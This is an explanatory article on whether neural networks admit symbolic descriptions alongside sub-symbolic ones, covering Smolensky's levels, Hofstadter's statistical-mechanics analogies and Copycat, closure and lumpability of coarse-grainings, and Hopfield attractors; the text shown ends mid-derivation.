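# Symbolic and Sub-symbolic Descriptions of Neural Networks

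## What are a symbolic and a sub-symbolic description of a network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a very large number of multiplications and additions. These networks now translate text, write code and recognise faces. When people explain how they do such things themselves, they talk about concepts, rules and beliefs instead. They might say, for example, that a verb must be plural because its noun is plural.

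A sub-symbolic description of a network gives the numerical activities of its units and the weights between them. A symbolic description gives discrete concepts, structures built from those concepts, and rules that operate on the structures. Both descriptions may fit the same network. Researchers have disputed for some forty years whether the sub-symbolic description can be mapped onto the symbolic one, how precisely, and for which networks. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, trace the dispute to the early 1980s, when a group of cognitive scientists revived network designs from the 1940s and 1950s and proposed them as a "subsymbolic alternative" to the symbolic models of the day. This approach became known as connectionism.

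The success of neural networks has made the question more pressing. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows a linguist's syntax tree of a sentence beside the list of decimal numbers that a network uses to encode the same sentence. Nothing in the list looks like a tree, yet networks do very well at language, mathematics and programming, where the traditional theories are symbolic.

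### Units, weights and activation vectors

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes the basic parts of a network, which have changed little since. A unit is a simple computing element that holds one number, its activation. Each connection between two units has a numerical weight. One unit's influence on another is the sending unit's activation times the weight of the connection. Usually, a unit adds up the influences it receives and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. An activation vector is the list of activations of a group of units at one moment.

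Most networks arrange their units in layers. The input layer holds a numerical encoding of a picture or a sentence, the output layer holds the result, and hidden layers lie between them. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly feeds in examples, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The examples determine what the input and output units should hold but not what the hidden units should stand for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

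In a feedforward network, activity runs once from input to output. A recurrent network feeds activity back into itself, so its present state depends on its earlier states as well as on the new input. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a text. Large language models have billions of weights. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token and update it at each layer with a weighted mixture of vectors from other positions.

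### A network for recognising rooms

*Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, presents a network small enough to describe completely. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, was another name for connectionism.) The network has 40 units, each standing for one descriptor of a room, such as "oven", "bed", "ceiling" or "very small". The researchers asked two people to imagine an office and say which of the 40 descriptors applied to it. They did the same for living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, and repeated the process until they had 16 descriptions of each type of room, 80 in all. They do not claim that this was a formal experiment, and they adjusted the data slightly to bring out certain points.

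This network had no training. The authors calculated the weight between any two units *i* and *j* directly from the descriptions:

$$w_{ij} = \ln \frac{P(\text{both on}) \times P(\text{both off})}{P(\text{only } i \text{ on}) \times P(\text{only } j \text{ on})}$$

Suppose "oven" and "stove" occur together in 15 descriptions and are both absent from 60, while "oven" occurs without "stove" in 3 and "stove" without "oven" in 2. The weight between their units is then ln(15 × 60 / (3 × 2)), or about 5, and the units strongly excite each other. If two descriptors occur together once, each occur without the other 16 times, and are both absent 47 times, the weight is about −1.7 and their units inhibit each other. Descriptors that vary independently get a weight of zero. Each unit also has a constant input, or bias, which is positive if the descriptor usually applies and negative if it usually does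 not.

A run starts with one or more units fixed at 1, while the rest are free to change. The program repeatedly picks a unit, adds up its inputs, and pushes its activation towards 1 if the total is above zero and towards 0 otherwise. With "oven" and "ceiling" fixed on, "coffee-cup" comes on weakly, followed by "sink" and "refrigerator", then "small", then "toaster" and "coffeepot". The activations stop changing with fifteen units on, including "stove", "cupboard" and "clock".

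The sub-symbolic description of this run consists of 40 numbers, a table of weights and a rule for updating one number at a time. A symbolic description of the same run is much shorter: the room has an oven, so it is a kitchen; kitchens are small and have a sink, a stove and a refrigerator, so this room is small and has them too.

The short version captures a real regularity. Forty on-off units have 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, about 1.1 trillion, but with a single descriptor fixed, the network always settled into one of five, which correspond to the five types of room. However, a list of five room types with their standard contents doesn't include the pattern the network settled into when "bed" and "sofa" were both fixed on. That pattern includes "large", "easy-chair", "floor-lamp" and "fireplace", and the paper describes it as a large, fancy bedroom.

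### What makes a system symbolic

The classic definition of a symbol system comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the 1975 Turing Award lecture by Newell and Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research. They define symbols as physical patterns that can occur as components of larger patterns, called expressions or symbol structures. A physical symbol system contains a collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. In the rooms example, the symbols might be OVEN, ROOM-1 and KITCHEN. "ROOM-1 contains OVEN" would be an expression, and one of the processes would use it to create another, "ROOM-1 is a KITCHEN".

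An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program. Newell and Simon also require, among other things, that a symbol can designate any expression, that expressions persist until a process changes or deletes them, and that the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of them.

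They then hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system would turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. So if the hypothesis is right, anyone who analyzes a generally intelligent neural network should find symbols, expressions and processes inside it, whatever its builders intended.

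The room network fails Newell and Simon's definition on at least one count, because it stores no expression about kitchens. When the kitchen pattern is not active, it exists nowhere in the machine. The network stores only weights, which form the pattern again given a suitable input and also serve the other four rooms. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes this as the main difference between such a memory and a conventional computer's. But a symbolic description requires less than Newell and Simon's definition. A network may store no expressions and still pass through states that concepts and rules describe correctly.

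### Local and distributed coding

The simplest way to represent concepts in a network is to give each one its own unit, which Hinton and colleagues call a local representation. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts.

The room network uses both local and distributed coding. It codes furniture locally, with one unit for ovens and another for beds. It codes rooms in a distributed way. No unit stands for "kitchen", and the "telephone" unit is part of the kitchen pattern but could equally be part of an office pattern. Whether a network's coding is local or distributed therefore depends on which concepts one asks about. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge that the single unit for "television" is a simplification. In a more realistic model, a television would be a pattern over many units,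 and the pattern for a bedroom television might differ from the one for a living-room television.

In a distributed code, two activation vectors can be nearly the same, so what the network learns about one also affects the other. Symbols lack this property because two symbols are either the same or different. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that encodes chimpanzees and gorillas as similar patterns. If training adjusts the weights to record that chimpanzees like onions, the same adjustment raises the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. If each species has its own unit instead, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect the gorilla unit, and the designer has to add another mechanism to apply the fact to gorillas.

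The distinction between local and distributed coding does not match the one between symbolic models and neural networks. In some local networks, activation spreads from one concept's unit to those of related concepts, so many units are active together, and Hinton and colleagues concede that local and distributed coding are then hard to tell apart. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* adds that the sharing of features among several concepts does not reliably separate connectionist models from classical ones either. Finding that a network spreads its concepts over many units is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a symbolic description of it will fail.

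### Smolensky's three levels

Smolensky expanded the contrast between numbers and concepts into three levels of description. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task. The subconceptual level uses the activations of units and the equations that govern them. The neural level, the lowest, describes actual brain cells.

He kept the neural and subconceptual levels apart because the units in his models are not neurons. Neurons interact in ways that depend on their positions in space, and they exchange many types of signal, while the units have no position and exchange only one type. The neural level does not apply to a network that isn't meant as a model of a brain, so the question there is how the two levels above it map onto each other.

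He calls unit activities "subsymbols" because he sees them as constituents of symbols. Where a symbolic model has one symbol, a connectionist model typically has many active units, each of which carries a small part of what the symbol stands for. His example is a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that produced the past tense of English verbs. At the conceptual level the task involves words such as "go" and "went", but the network encoded "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which few English speakers have ever consciously considered.

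Smolensky gave a reason to expect this. If each unit stood for an everyday concept and each weight for how strongly two concepts are associated, activity spreading through the network might explain how quickly people name words. But he thought such a network could never answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Symbolic programs can do these tasks because they perform complicated operations on elements with simple meanings. A unit can do little more than add and multiply, so the meanings have to be complicated instead, and everyday concepts have to be patterns over many units. The room network only partly meets this standard, because "oven" is already an everyday concept and only the room types are patterns over something finer.

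Subsymbols also differ from symbols in that they enter into arithmetic. One step in a symbolic account, such as fetching an item from memory, may correspond to thousands of numerical steps. According to Smolensky, how closely a conceptual description can follow those steps depends on the kind of thinking. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) also treats the two accounts as complementary. It assigns sub-symbolic processes to what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, which concerns how a system carries out a computation rather than what it computes.

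### Labels, structure and rules

"The network has a symbolic description" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

1. Labels: a state of the network corresponds to a symbol, such as "kitchen".
2. Structure: the state has the internal structure of a symbolic expression, with identifiable parts in identifiable positions.
3. Rules: the changes from one state to the next follow symbolic rules.

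Labels suit the room network well because its settled patterns fall into a few distinct groups that people already have names for. This nearly meets one of the criteria for a symbolic representation in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026), that it occupy one of a set of discrete states rather than a point on a gradient. The match is imperfect because the network passes through intermediate states before settling, and the fancy bedroom falls outside the five standard patterns.

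Labeling the concepts in a vector does not show how they are related. McCoy and colleagues show why with the simplest way of combining concepts in a vector, adding them. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. But a sum is the same in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector. An observer could correctly label that vector with all three words without being able to tell who chases whom. The room network has the same limitation. It has a unit for the clock and a unit for the stove, but it would be in the same state whether the clock was above or below the stove.

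The five units for size inhibit one another, so normally only one stays on. Rumelhart and colleagues compare the group to a slot that takes a value, such as "small" for a kitchen or "medium" for a bedroom. But "small" can fill only this slot, so the network cannot use it to form "small television". *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* requires that a symbol be able to occupy several structural roles, and "small" does not meet that requirement.

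A network can have structured states without following rules. A larger room network might have one group of units for the upper object and another for the lower, each able to hold the pattern for any object. Its states would distinguish the clock above the stove from the stove above the clock. Suppose this network is trained to produce "Y is below X" when given "X is above Y". It might succeed for clocks and stoves, which were common in its training examples, but produce nonsense for a toaster above a bathtub. Every input state would have the right parts in the right places, but no rule about X and Y would describe what the network did with them. Studying single states would not reveal this, so a researcher has to follow how the state changes across many different fillers.

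Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known critics of connectionism, made both demands separately. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), they required representations to have a combinatorial structure and the operations on them to be sensitive to that structure. They held that only the two together could explain a mind's capacity, in principle, to think an unlimited number of thoughts. The second demand excludes some exact rules. For example, a turnstile goes from "locked" to "unlocked" when someone inserts a coin, and back again when someone pushes through. Its changes follow rules exactly, but those rules apply to whole states, which have no parts. A network could match such a machine in every detail without meeting either demand.

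## What did Hofstadter take from statistical mechanics?

Physicists understand well how two very different descriptions can fit the same gas. A gas consists of molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but an engineer can describe it by its temperature, pressure and volume. Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives such large-scale quantities from the motion of the molecules. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued since the 1970s that thoughts are related to neurons much as these quantities are related to molecules. He came to the comparison from physics. Hofstadter was once a solid-state physicist and is the son of a Nobel laureate in physics, according to Landsman's (2007) review of his book *I Am a Strange Loop*.

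Hofstadter wrote mostly about brains, but his argument extends to artificial networks because he holds that only the patterns formed by the small parts matter, not the material they are made of.

### How temperature and pressure come from molecules

Suppose a molecule of mass *m* bounces back and forth in a cubic box with sides of length *L*. When it hits the right-hand wall at speed *v*ₓ, its momentum changes by 2*mv*ₓ. It comes back to that wall after a time 2*L*/*v*ₓ, so its average push on the wall is *mv*ₓ²/*L*. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall has area *L*², so this one molecule contributes a pressure of *mv*ₓ²/*V*, where *V* is the volume of the box. If *N* molecules move equally in all directions, the average of *v*ₓ² is a third of the average of *v*², and the total pressure *P* satisfies

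$$PV = \tfrac{1}{3} N m \overline{v^2}$$

Measurements on thin gases give *PV* = *NkT*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is a constant. The two equations agree if

$$\tfrac{1}{2} m \overline{v^2} = \tfrac{3}{2} kT$$

The temperature of a gas measures the average energy of its molecules' motion. Nitrogen molecules at room temperature typically move at about 500 metres per second.

The derivation replaces an enormous number of velocities with one average. An example with 100 units, each either on or off, shows why this causes so little error. The units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Only one pattern has every unit on, but about 1.0 × 10²⁹, or 8%, have exactly 50 on, and about 96% have between 40 and 60 on. If all patterns are equally likely, an observer who knows nothing about any single unit can still predict quite well how many are on. Physicists call a complete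 pattern a microstate, and a class of patterns that share a coarse description, such as "50 on", a macrostate.

The prediction becomes more accurate as the number of units grows. The count typically differs from half the total by about 5 for 100 units and by about 500 for a million, so the relative error falls from 10% to 0.1%. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so the error there is far too small to notice.

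Counting microstates also gives a more general definition of temperature, one that applies to solids and magnets as well as gases. Let *W* be the number of microstates that a body can be in when its energy is *E*. Then

$$\frac{1}{kT} = \frac{d \ln W}{dE}$$

When two bodies touch, energy moves between them until it is divided in the way that allows the most joint microstates. At that point, the right-hand side is equal for both bodies, so they have the same temperature. This is why temperature, rather than some other average, determines which way heat flows.

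### The ant colony

Hofstadter first wrote at length about levels in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In Chapter X, "Levels of Description, and Computer Systems", he points out that people understand complicated systems by grouping small parts into larger ones and forgetting the details. They give up some determinism for simplicity, since the high-level account usually predicts less exactly than the low-level one.

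The dialogue that follows, "Ant Fugue", applies this to a mind. One character, an anteater, converses with an ant colony called Aunt Hillary by drawing trails in the ground and watching how the ants' trails change in response. No ant understands the conversation. When a few ants happen to gather, others may join them, and the group becomes a team if it passes a certain size. Otherwise it falls apart. Teams form larger teams, some of which carry ants of a particular type to the part of the colony that needs them and then dissolve. Hofstadter calls these carrier teams "signals" and reserves "symbols" for teams at a still higher level, which can trigger one another.

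The symbols in the colony are themselves active, unlike letters on a page, which someone has to read or move. This is Hofstadter's main departure from the physical symbol systems of Newell and Simon, in which separate processes create, copy and modify the expressions.

The book leaves open how neurons give rise to symbols. Davis, who reviewed it, finds two central questions in it: how neuron firings lead to the activation of symbols, and whether that activation can be described without mentioning neurons. If it can, the same thoughts could run on other hardware, including a computer. Davis thinks Hofstadter illuminates the existence of levels but doesn't reconcile them. Hofstadter describes thoughts as "floating" on the brain's hardware, and Davis objects that this remains only a metaphor. The criticism is fair when applied to the ants. Hofstadter stipulates in the dialogue that teams become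 symbols and that the anteater can read them, but he doesn't derive either from the behaviour of ants, whereas the physicist does derive pressure from the behaviour of molecules.

### Against passive symbols

Hofstadter turned the picture into an argument about artificial intelligence in a technical report of November 1982, *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation*. He later included it in his collection *Metamagical Themas* as "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream". The Boolean dream is the belief, which he traces to the nineteenth-century logician George Boole, that thinking consists of applying formal rules to symbols.

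Hofstadter claims that rules govern the brain at the level of its neurons, not its thoughts. He does not deny that a machine could think. Davis reports the same position in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that the hidden hardware level is formal while the thoughts that depend on it are informal. A neuron follows the laws of neurophysiology just as an ant follows its instincts. When a person's thoughts happen to follow logic, that regularity results from all this activity, and no part of the brain looks up a logical rule and applies it.

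Much of the disagreement was about speed. Herbert Simon had said that everything of interest in cognition happens above the level of 100 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to recognise one's mother. Hofstadter replied that it all happens below that level. In his view, a program that starts with a symbol for "mother" and reasons about her has skipped the hard part, because the process that recognises her with a new haircut or in a bad photograph is what makes the concept useful. He called these fast, unconscious processes "subcognition". A *New York Times* article from around that time, quoted in the forum discussion *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, reports his complaint that AI had imitated logic and deduction at the expense of subcognition and needed to be stood on its head.

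Even if recognition depends on many small processes with no symbols in them, the concepts they produce might still combine according to strict rules, just as a calculator does exact arithmetic with noisy analogue transistors. Hofstadter's argument therefore supports a claim about how concepts arise much better than one about how they combine. He thought the two were inseparable, because concepts that shift with context can't serve as the fixed tokens that formal rules need.

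### The careenium

*Metamagical Themas* also contains a dialogue called "Who Shoves Whom Around Inside the Careenium?", and Hofstadter returned to the careenium in chapter 3 of *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). The careenium is an imaginary frictionless pool table covered with tiny marbles, which he calls "simms", for "small interacting marbles" with an extra *m* for "magnetic". The marbles careen around and bounce off one another, so far resembling a two-dimensional gas.

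He then adds two things that an ideal gas lacks. The marbles are magnetic, so slow ones stick together in large clusters, or "simmballs", which constantly lose a few marbles and gain others. The table's walls also flex when something outside touches them, which disturbs the marbles, and the marbles slowly move the clusters. Hofstadter asks the reader to suppose that one cluster always reacts to breezes and another to sharp blows. Someone who knew how to read the clusters could then tell what had happened outside the table.

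At normal speed, the marbles dash about and the clusters hardly move. From further away, in time-lapse, the marbles blur into a grey background and the clusters appear to push each other around. Hofstadter says that both views are true and that nothing in the distant view breaks the laws of physics. He also holds that only the distant view can show one idea leading to another, and that the details of the collisions are irrelevant to it because other collisions would have done just as well.

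Hofstadter makes the comparison with physics most explicit in Chapter 2 of the same book. Thermodynamics is the study of heat, temperature and pressure as large-scale quantities. By analogy, he calls the study of large-scale patterns of thought "thinkodynamics", which covers how people choose, make mistakes and are reminded of things. "Mentalics" covers small-scale events in the brain, such as the passage of chemicals between neurons, and "statistical mentalics" is the averaged behaviour of huge numbers of these events. He summarises the relationship as "Thinkodynamics is explained by statistical mentalics". He adds that one can bypass statistical mentalics by talking in terms of thinkodynamics, just as an engine designer ignores the paths of the molecules.

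He argues for the converse with examples. Each car in a traffic jam is stopped because the next one blocks it, but the useful explanation may be that a baseball game has just ended. In another example, a network of spring-loaded dominoes tests whether 641 is prime, and one stretch of dominoes falls only if the machine finds a divisor. If an observer asks why a domino in that stretch never falls, "because its neighbour never falls" is true, but "because 641 is prime" is a much better answer. Maden (2025), in *Do Neurons Push Thoughts Around?*, reads these examples as showing that patterns have real causal power. Hofstadter's own wording ties this power to explanation, in that primality counts as a cause because the most efficient and illuminating account of the dominoes depends on it.

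The dominoes and the gas support Hofstadter's argument in different ways, though, and he doesn't distinguish them. A gas has a temperature because of averaging, and its temperature would be nearly the same if a million molecules vanished. The domino machine computes primes because someone arranged it carefully, and removing one domino could ruin the result. When Hofstadter says that the high level is sealed off from the low one, he appeals to averaging. His example is that a million coin flips will reliably give within one percent of 500,000 heads, whatever the coins are made of. He is right, since that margin is ten times the typical deviation, but the example gives no reason to expect the same reliability from a system whose behaviour depends on how its parts are connected.

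Hofstadter himself acknowledges limits to the analogy. He calls the careenium far-fetched and only a metaphor. He says that patterns of firing in real brains "presumably somehow" represent things. He notes that a gas allows one jump from molecules to the whole, while a brain has many intermediate levels. He also lists large-scale events that small differences can tip, including a basketball shot and the words a person ends up using to express a thought. If that is right, part of thinking is sensitive to small differences in a way that the large-scale behavior of a gas is not. Landsman complains in a review that the book rests entirely on analogies and metaphors, cites no serious laboratory experiment, and makes no effort to show how a brain could sustain the process it describes.

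### Copycat and its temperature

Hofstadter built programs that implemented part of his view. The best known is Copycat, which he developed with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in the 1980s. It solves puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" Most people say *ijl*, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with its successor. But *ijd* also fits, if the rule is to replace the last letter with *d*.

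Copycat works through the puzzle using many small procedures called codelets, each of which does one minor job, with no master program in charge. One codelet might detect that *b* follows *a*. Others might propose that *i*, *j* and *k* form a group, that *c* corresponds to *k*, or that an existing group should be broken up. The codelets act on a shared workspace and run in a partly random order. They also draw on a network of concepts, such as "successor", "last" and "opposite". When codelets find successors in the puzzle, the concept "successor" becomes more active, and codelets that look for more successors become more likely to run.

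The resulting search explores many interpretations at once and spends more effort on those that seem promising. Dennett (1996), in *Hofstadter's quest*, describes this as a "parallel terraced scan", in which complex mental phenomena arise from mechanical parts acting together without central control.

Copycat's temperature measures how poorly organised the workspace is. It starts high, when the program has found no connections between the letters. It falls as codelets build groups and correspondences that fit together, and it can rise again if codelets break those structures. The temperature controls how randomly the program chooses between options. When it is high, the program often tries options that look weak, and when it is low, the program nearly always takes the one that looks best.

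As a simplified example, suppose the program chooses between two options with strengths 2 and 1, each with probability proportional to its strength raised to a power that depends on temperature. At a high temperature the power might be ½, so the program picks the stronger option 59% of the time. At a low temperature the power might be 4, so it picks the stronger option 94% of the time.

The final temperature also indicates how coherent an answer is. When asked what *xyz* changes to, Copycat can't replace *z* with its successor because its alphabet ends there. It usually answers *xyd*. Less often, it links *a* and *z* as opposite ends of the alphabet, reverses the rule, and replaces the first letter with its predecessor to get *wyz*. In Mitchell and Hofstadter's runs, *wyz* had a lower average final temperature than *xyd*, which indicates that the less common answer was more coherent.

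Copycat shows that many small random steps can produce sensible and sometimes surprising answers, which supports Hofstadter's claim that intelligent behaviour needs no central rule-follower. But the program computes its temperature from the quality of the structures in the workspace and then feeds it back into the codelets' choices, whereas a gas's temperature is an average of its molecules' motion. Copycat's builders also wrote its concepts in by hand, with nodes for "successor" and "opposite". The concepts' activity varies and the links between them can tighten or loosen, but no concept forms out of parts that have no concepts in them. The formation of concepts from such parts is taken for granted in Copycat, as it was in the ant colony and the careenium.

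### What would play the part of temperature for a concept?

A fixed amount of simple gas needs only two large-scale variables, since its volume and temperature determine its pressure. Physicists can justify this choice because collisions between molecules leave the total energy unchanged and the walls hold the volume fixed, while nearly every other feature of the arrangement disappears within a fraction of a second. People have many thousands of concepts, and Hofstadter offers no comparable way to work out from the neurons which concepts a description should use.

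Averaging also works in a gas because the molecules are interchangeable, so the temperature stays the same if two of them swap velocities. The units of a network are not interchangeable. In the room network of Rumelhart and colleagues, the kitchen pattern had 15 of the 40 units on. About 40 billion patterns have 15 units on, and very few of them resemble a kitchen. If "oven" and "bed" swap activations, the count stays the same, but "oven" is now off and "bed" is on. The pattern is a kitchen because of which units are on, and the simplest average, the fraction of units that are on, omits that information.

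The ant colony has the same problem. In the dialogue, Aunt Hillary's ants once formed a different colony with a different personality. A storm scattered them, and they regrouped to form Aunt Hillary. Rearranging the molecules of a gas in this way would not change its temperature.

Concepts also affect one another when they combine. Two bodies of gas at the same temperature stay at that temperature when they mix, but fixing both "bed" and "sofa" on in the room network produced a result that included a fireplace, which belongs to neither a bed nor a sofa. A concept can also take different roles in a structure, as cats do in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", while a single number such as a temperature has no roles to fill.

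The best reply for Hofstadter is that statistical mechanics has better examples than gases. In a magnet, the atoms behave like compass needles, and the important large-scale variable is how well they line up. A similar variable for a network is the number of units that agree with a chosen reference pattern. Suppose a network has 100 units and a reference pattern for "kitchen". About 1.7 × 10¹³ states agree with the pattern in exactly 90 units, so a single value of this variable still covers a huge number of microstates. A random state would agree in about 50 units and would hardly ever reach 90. Each concept can have its own reference pattern, so there can be many variables, and the arithmetic of averaging still applies because each one is a sum over many units.

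There are even theorems of the kind the analogy needs. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network whose weights store patterns and move the network's state towards a stored pattern that it resembles. A few years later, other physicists calculated that a large network of this kind can store about 14 random patterns for every 100 units before recall breaks down. The reply also suits the careenium better than a comparison with an ideal gas, since a cluster of magnetic marbles is an ordered structure rather than an average over the whole table.

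This repairs only part of the analogy. The calculation assumes random, unrelated patterns, whereas the concepts "chimpanzee" and "gorilla" have a great deal in common. In a trained network, the reference patterns also aren't given in advance, so someone has to find them before counting agreement with them. The count then provides a label for a state, such as "mostly a kitchen", but doesn't specify relations such as who chases whom. It also doesn't determine what the network will do next, because two states that match the kitchen pattern equally well may differ from it in different units, and then settle into patterns for different rooms.

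## When may many network states be treated as one symbolic state?

Network states that share a label, such as "mostly a kitchen", can therefore be treated as one symbolic state only if the current label, together with any input, is enough to predict the next label.

### Two routes to the next symbol

Let *x* be a microstate of the network and *F*(*x*) the microstate one step later. An alignment map *m* assigns a symbol to each microstate, and a symbolic rule *G* assigns a next symbol to each symbol. The symbolic description is exact if

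$$m(F(x)) = G(m(x)) \quad \text{for every relevant } x$$

The left side runs the network for one step and then reads off the symbol, while the right side reads off the symbol first and then applies the rule. If the two sides are always equal, the grouping is a closed coarse-graining. For a network that receives an input *u* at each step, the condition becomes *m*(*F*(*x*, *u*)) = *G*(*m*(*x*), *u*).

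We can check a grouping without knowing *G* in advance, because a suitable *G* exists as long as no two microstates with the same symbol lead to microstates with different symbols.

Suppose a network has three on-off units, and at each step every unit takes the majority value of all three. The network has eight microstates.

| State | Next state | Majority, now → next | First unit, now → next |
|---|---|---|---|
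| 000 | 000 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 001 | 000 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 010 | 000 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 011 | 111 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| 100 | 000 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 101 | 111 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 110 | 111 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Grouping the states by majority is closed, and the symbolic rule is that the majority stays the same. Grouping them by whether the first unit is on isn't closed. For example, 100 and 110 both have the first unit on, but 100 goes to 000 and 110 goes to 111, so no rule about the first unit alone can predict its next value in both cases.

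The phrase "every relevant *x*" matters because after one step the network is always in 000 or 111, and in those two states the first unit perfectly predicts what follows. Someone who watched the network only after it had settled could reasonably conclude that the first unit was the symbol. They would discover the mistake only if the network were in a state such as 100.

### Exact laws for noisy networks

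In a noisy network, the present microstate gives only probabilities for the next one. All microstates with the same symbol must then give the same probability for each possible next symbol. Mathematicians call a grouping with this property lumpable.

Suppose that each of the three units, after taking the majority value, flips with probability 0.1. From any state with majority 0, the units first go to 000, and the majority changes only if at least two of them then flip. The probability of this is

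$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The same calculation applies to majority 1. The majority therefore follows an exact law, changing with probability 0.028 at each step whatever the microstate. It has about a 78% chance of being the same ten steps later, and knowing the individual units would not improve that forecast.

The first unit follows no such law. It will be on at the next step with probability 0.1 if the state is 100, but 0.9 if the state is 110. In a long run of the network, the first unit therefore seems to have a memory. When it is on, it stays on with probability 0.89 if it was also on one step earlier, but only 0.55 if it was off, because the earlier value is evidence about the other two units.

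Closure also depends on the order of updates. Suppose that one randomly chosen unit updates at each step and takes the wrong value with probability 0.1. The state 111 cannot lose its majority in a single step, but 110 loses it with probability 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.07, so grouping by majority is no longer closed. Grouping by the number of units that are on is still closed because the three units are interchangeable, but it has four macrostates instead of two.

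### Software-like levels

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) built a general theory of closed levels in *Software in the natural world*, using a computer program as their model. When a program runs the command *c* = *a* + *b*, the value of *c* depends on the values of *a* and *b* and not on the electrons in the transistors, so the program's variables form a level with its own laws.

They distinguish three kinds of closure:

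- A level has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete microscopic past does.
- It has causal closure if every microscopic difference that affects its future also appears as a difference at the level itself. Someone could then control the level without looking below it.
- It has computational closure if the simplest machine that predicts the level is a coarse-grained version of the simplest machine that predicts the microstates.

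Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. For a level that groups present microstates, either kind of closure implies computational closure, but the reverse does not hold.

One example is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule out of *n* moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If the first chamber holds *z* molecules, its count falls by one with probability *qz*/*n* and rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*. These probabilities depend only on *z*, not on which molecules are in each chamber, so the count is closed. Simulating the count alone therefore gives exactly the same statistics for the count as simulating every molecule.

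The theory also distinguishes strongly lumpable groupings, which are lumpable from any starting point, from weakly lumpable ones, which are lumpable only for particular starting distributions. Only strong lumpability guarantees causal closure. A symbolic law that holds for a trained network on ordinary inputs may therefore fail once an experiment pushes the network into an unusual state.

A closed description can also carry very little information about a system. Rosas and colleagues consider a ring of on-off cells in which each cell turns on if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours were on. Each cell contributes to three cells at the next step, so the parity of the whole ring (whether the number of "on" cells is odd or even) never changes. Parity is a closed description, but it captures only one constant bit of a system with *n* bits. *Emergence* (2025), a review of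 the concept across the sciences, raises the related objection that it is unclear how these closures relate to novelty, a common criterion for emergence.

Several of the worked examples rely on symmetry. The molecules in the Ehrenfest model are interchangeable, and so are the spins in a magnet that Rosas and colleagues analyse. The units of a trained network generally aren't interchangeable, so any closed levels it has must usually arise from something other than symmetry.

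### Attractors and Hopfield networks

Another source of closure is a network's tendency to settle. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which the network moves from many nearby starting states. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin. Attractors turn many microstates into a few distinct outcomes without anyone imposing a grouping.

The Hopfield network is the standard case. Its units take the value +1 or −1, and the weights come directly from the patterns it is to store. If *p*ᵢ^μ is the value of unit *i* in pattern μ, then for *n* units

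$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\mu} p_i^{\mu} p_j^{\mu}$$

Without noise, each unit takes the sign of its weighted input. If a three-unit network of this kind stores the single pattern 111, all its weights are equal and each unit takes the majority value. The earlier example was therefore a very small Hopfield network.

Hopfield showed why such networks settle. He defined an energy for each state,

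$$E = -\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} x_i x_j$$

A unit changes only when its value disagrees with the sign of its input. If the weights are symmetric, no unit connects to itself, and units update one at a time, each change lowers the energy *E*. There are finitely many states, so the network must eventually stop changing. With three units and weights of 1 between them, the energy is −3 for 000 and 111 and +1 for the other six states, so the network always ends in 000 or 111.

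Grouping states by basin is always closed if the network is deterministic and receives no new input, because *x* and *F*(*x*) end up in the same attractor. But the resulting rule is trivial, since the symbol never changes. The symbol can change only if inputs push the network from one basin to another. If each attractor is a single state and the network settles before each input arrives, each symbol corresponds to one microstate at that moment, so the next symbol depends only on the present symbol and the input. A recurrent network can behave like a finite-state machine in this way.

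The Hopfield network also has a more detailed closed description. Define the overlap with pattern μ as the average of *p*ᵢ^μ*x*ᵢ over all the units, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated state. The input to unit *j* is then

$$h_j = \sum_i w_{ij} x_i = \sum_{\mu} p_j^{\mu} \times (\text{overlap with pattern } \mu)$$

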